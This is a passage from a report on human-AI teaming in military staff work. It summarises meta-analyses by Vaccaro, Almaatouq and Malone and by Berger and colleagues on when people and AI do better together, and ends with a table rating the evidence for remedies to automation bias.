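Incident records could help people calibrate their trust if the records include how often people used the system. Suppose a system planned 20 routes after floods, six of them bad, and 400 in dry weather, four of them bad. Its error rates were 30% and 1%, but a record of only the bad routes would make the difference look small. Even with usage counts, records would omit errors that nobody noticed, and officers may hide mistakes if they expect punishment.

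CSET offers these as recommendations and reports no test of them. No published study appears to compare units with and without responsible-AI officers. The Army could make this comparison by introducing the officers in some units before others and counting how many planted errors each group catches. It would also need to check whether the officers have enough time and authority, because a captain who takes on the role alongside many other duties may change very little.

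### Do people and AI do better together?

All of these remedies are based on the assumption that a person and an AI can do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined this using data from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. If scores had a standard deviation of ten points, a g of 0.5 would be a gap of five points.

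| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Same comparison, where the person was better alone | 0.46 |
| Same comparison, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people using AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better at the task alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI managed 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people scored 55% alone and 69% with its help, which was worse than the AI alone. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when the AI is wrong.

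Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to these results, but the kind of task did. Combinations showed a performance loss when people chose among fixed options (−0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something, such as text or images (0.19, not significantly different from zero). Drafting a course of action is closer to creating and approving one is closer to choosing, so a staff might benefit from AI when drafting but not when approving.

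Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, replied that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which people found out whether each answer was right. In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, human–AI teams given explanations without this feedback did worse than the better partner alone (−0.31). Teams given both did better than that partner (0.30), but the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

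None of the studies randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result. In Bansal's experiments, participants received feedback after every answer and outperformed both people working alone and the AI alone, but they did just as well with a confidence score as with an explanation. Feedback may therefore matter more than the explanation. A staff can arrange feedback on bridge closures and vehicle identifications, but will rarely get it on a plan it rejected.

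The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* in October, covering 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures could change.

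In the update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but this could be because people accepted more advice, not because they judged it better. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and a person accepts 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The person is right 72% of the time. If an explanation raises those acceptance rates to 90% and 80%, the person's accuracy rises to 76%, even though they now follow a third more wrong advice.

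The update also found better results on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this association does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement. The 2024 analysis had found only three such experiments and no significant effect. In the convoy headquarters, software could calculate travel times for every road while an officer decided which roads were safe. The officer could draw on the sergeant's knowledge of the pier if she were able to share it.

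Comparing a human-AI team with the better of the two working alone can mislead a staff. The law or a commander may require a person to decide, and the headquarters may not know in advance whether the person or the software would do better. Whichever does better on average may also make the more harmful mistakes. But where software is clearly more accurate and its errors do little harm, such as in ordering trucks at a depot, a staff may do best to let it work and check a sample of the results.

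The table lists the evidence for each remedy. It includes one result from Skitka's two-person crews, who followed fewer wrong instructions after an explanation of both kinds of automation error.

| Remedy | Error it may reduce | Strength of evidence | Tested in teams? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing plans, reasons and predictions | Accepting bad plans and rejecting good ones | Moderate: several simulations, but extra detail sometimes backfired | No, one person with software |
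| Showing uncertainty on the map | Treating doubtful information as certain | Weak: mixed results and one small military study | No team result |
| Calibrated confidence scores | Checking the wrong recommendations | Mixed: good results in Bansal's tasks, no overall effect in the 2024 analysis | No |
| Explanations | Rejecting right advice | Mixed: they often increase acceptance of wrong advice too | No |
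| Forcing steps | Commission errors | Moderate: a clear effect in one online experiment, with no overall gain in accuracy | No |
| Accountability for accuracy | Omission and commission errors | Limited: an experiment with students | No |
| Explaining automation errors beforehand | Commission errors | Limited: one experiment with students | Yes, in pairs |
| Experiencing failures in training | The kind of error people practised | Limited: small laboratory experiments | No |
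| Practice without the tool | Loss of skill | Weak: evidence of skill loss, but no test of how much practice prevents it | No |
| Dividing the task between person and AI | Depends on the division | Suggestive: an association across experiments | No staff result |
| Responsible-AI officers and incident records | Repeated errors | Untested proposal | No |
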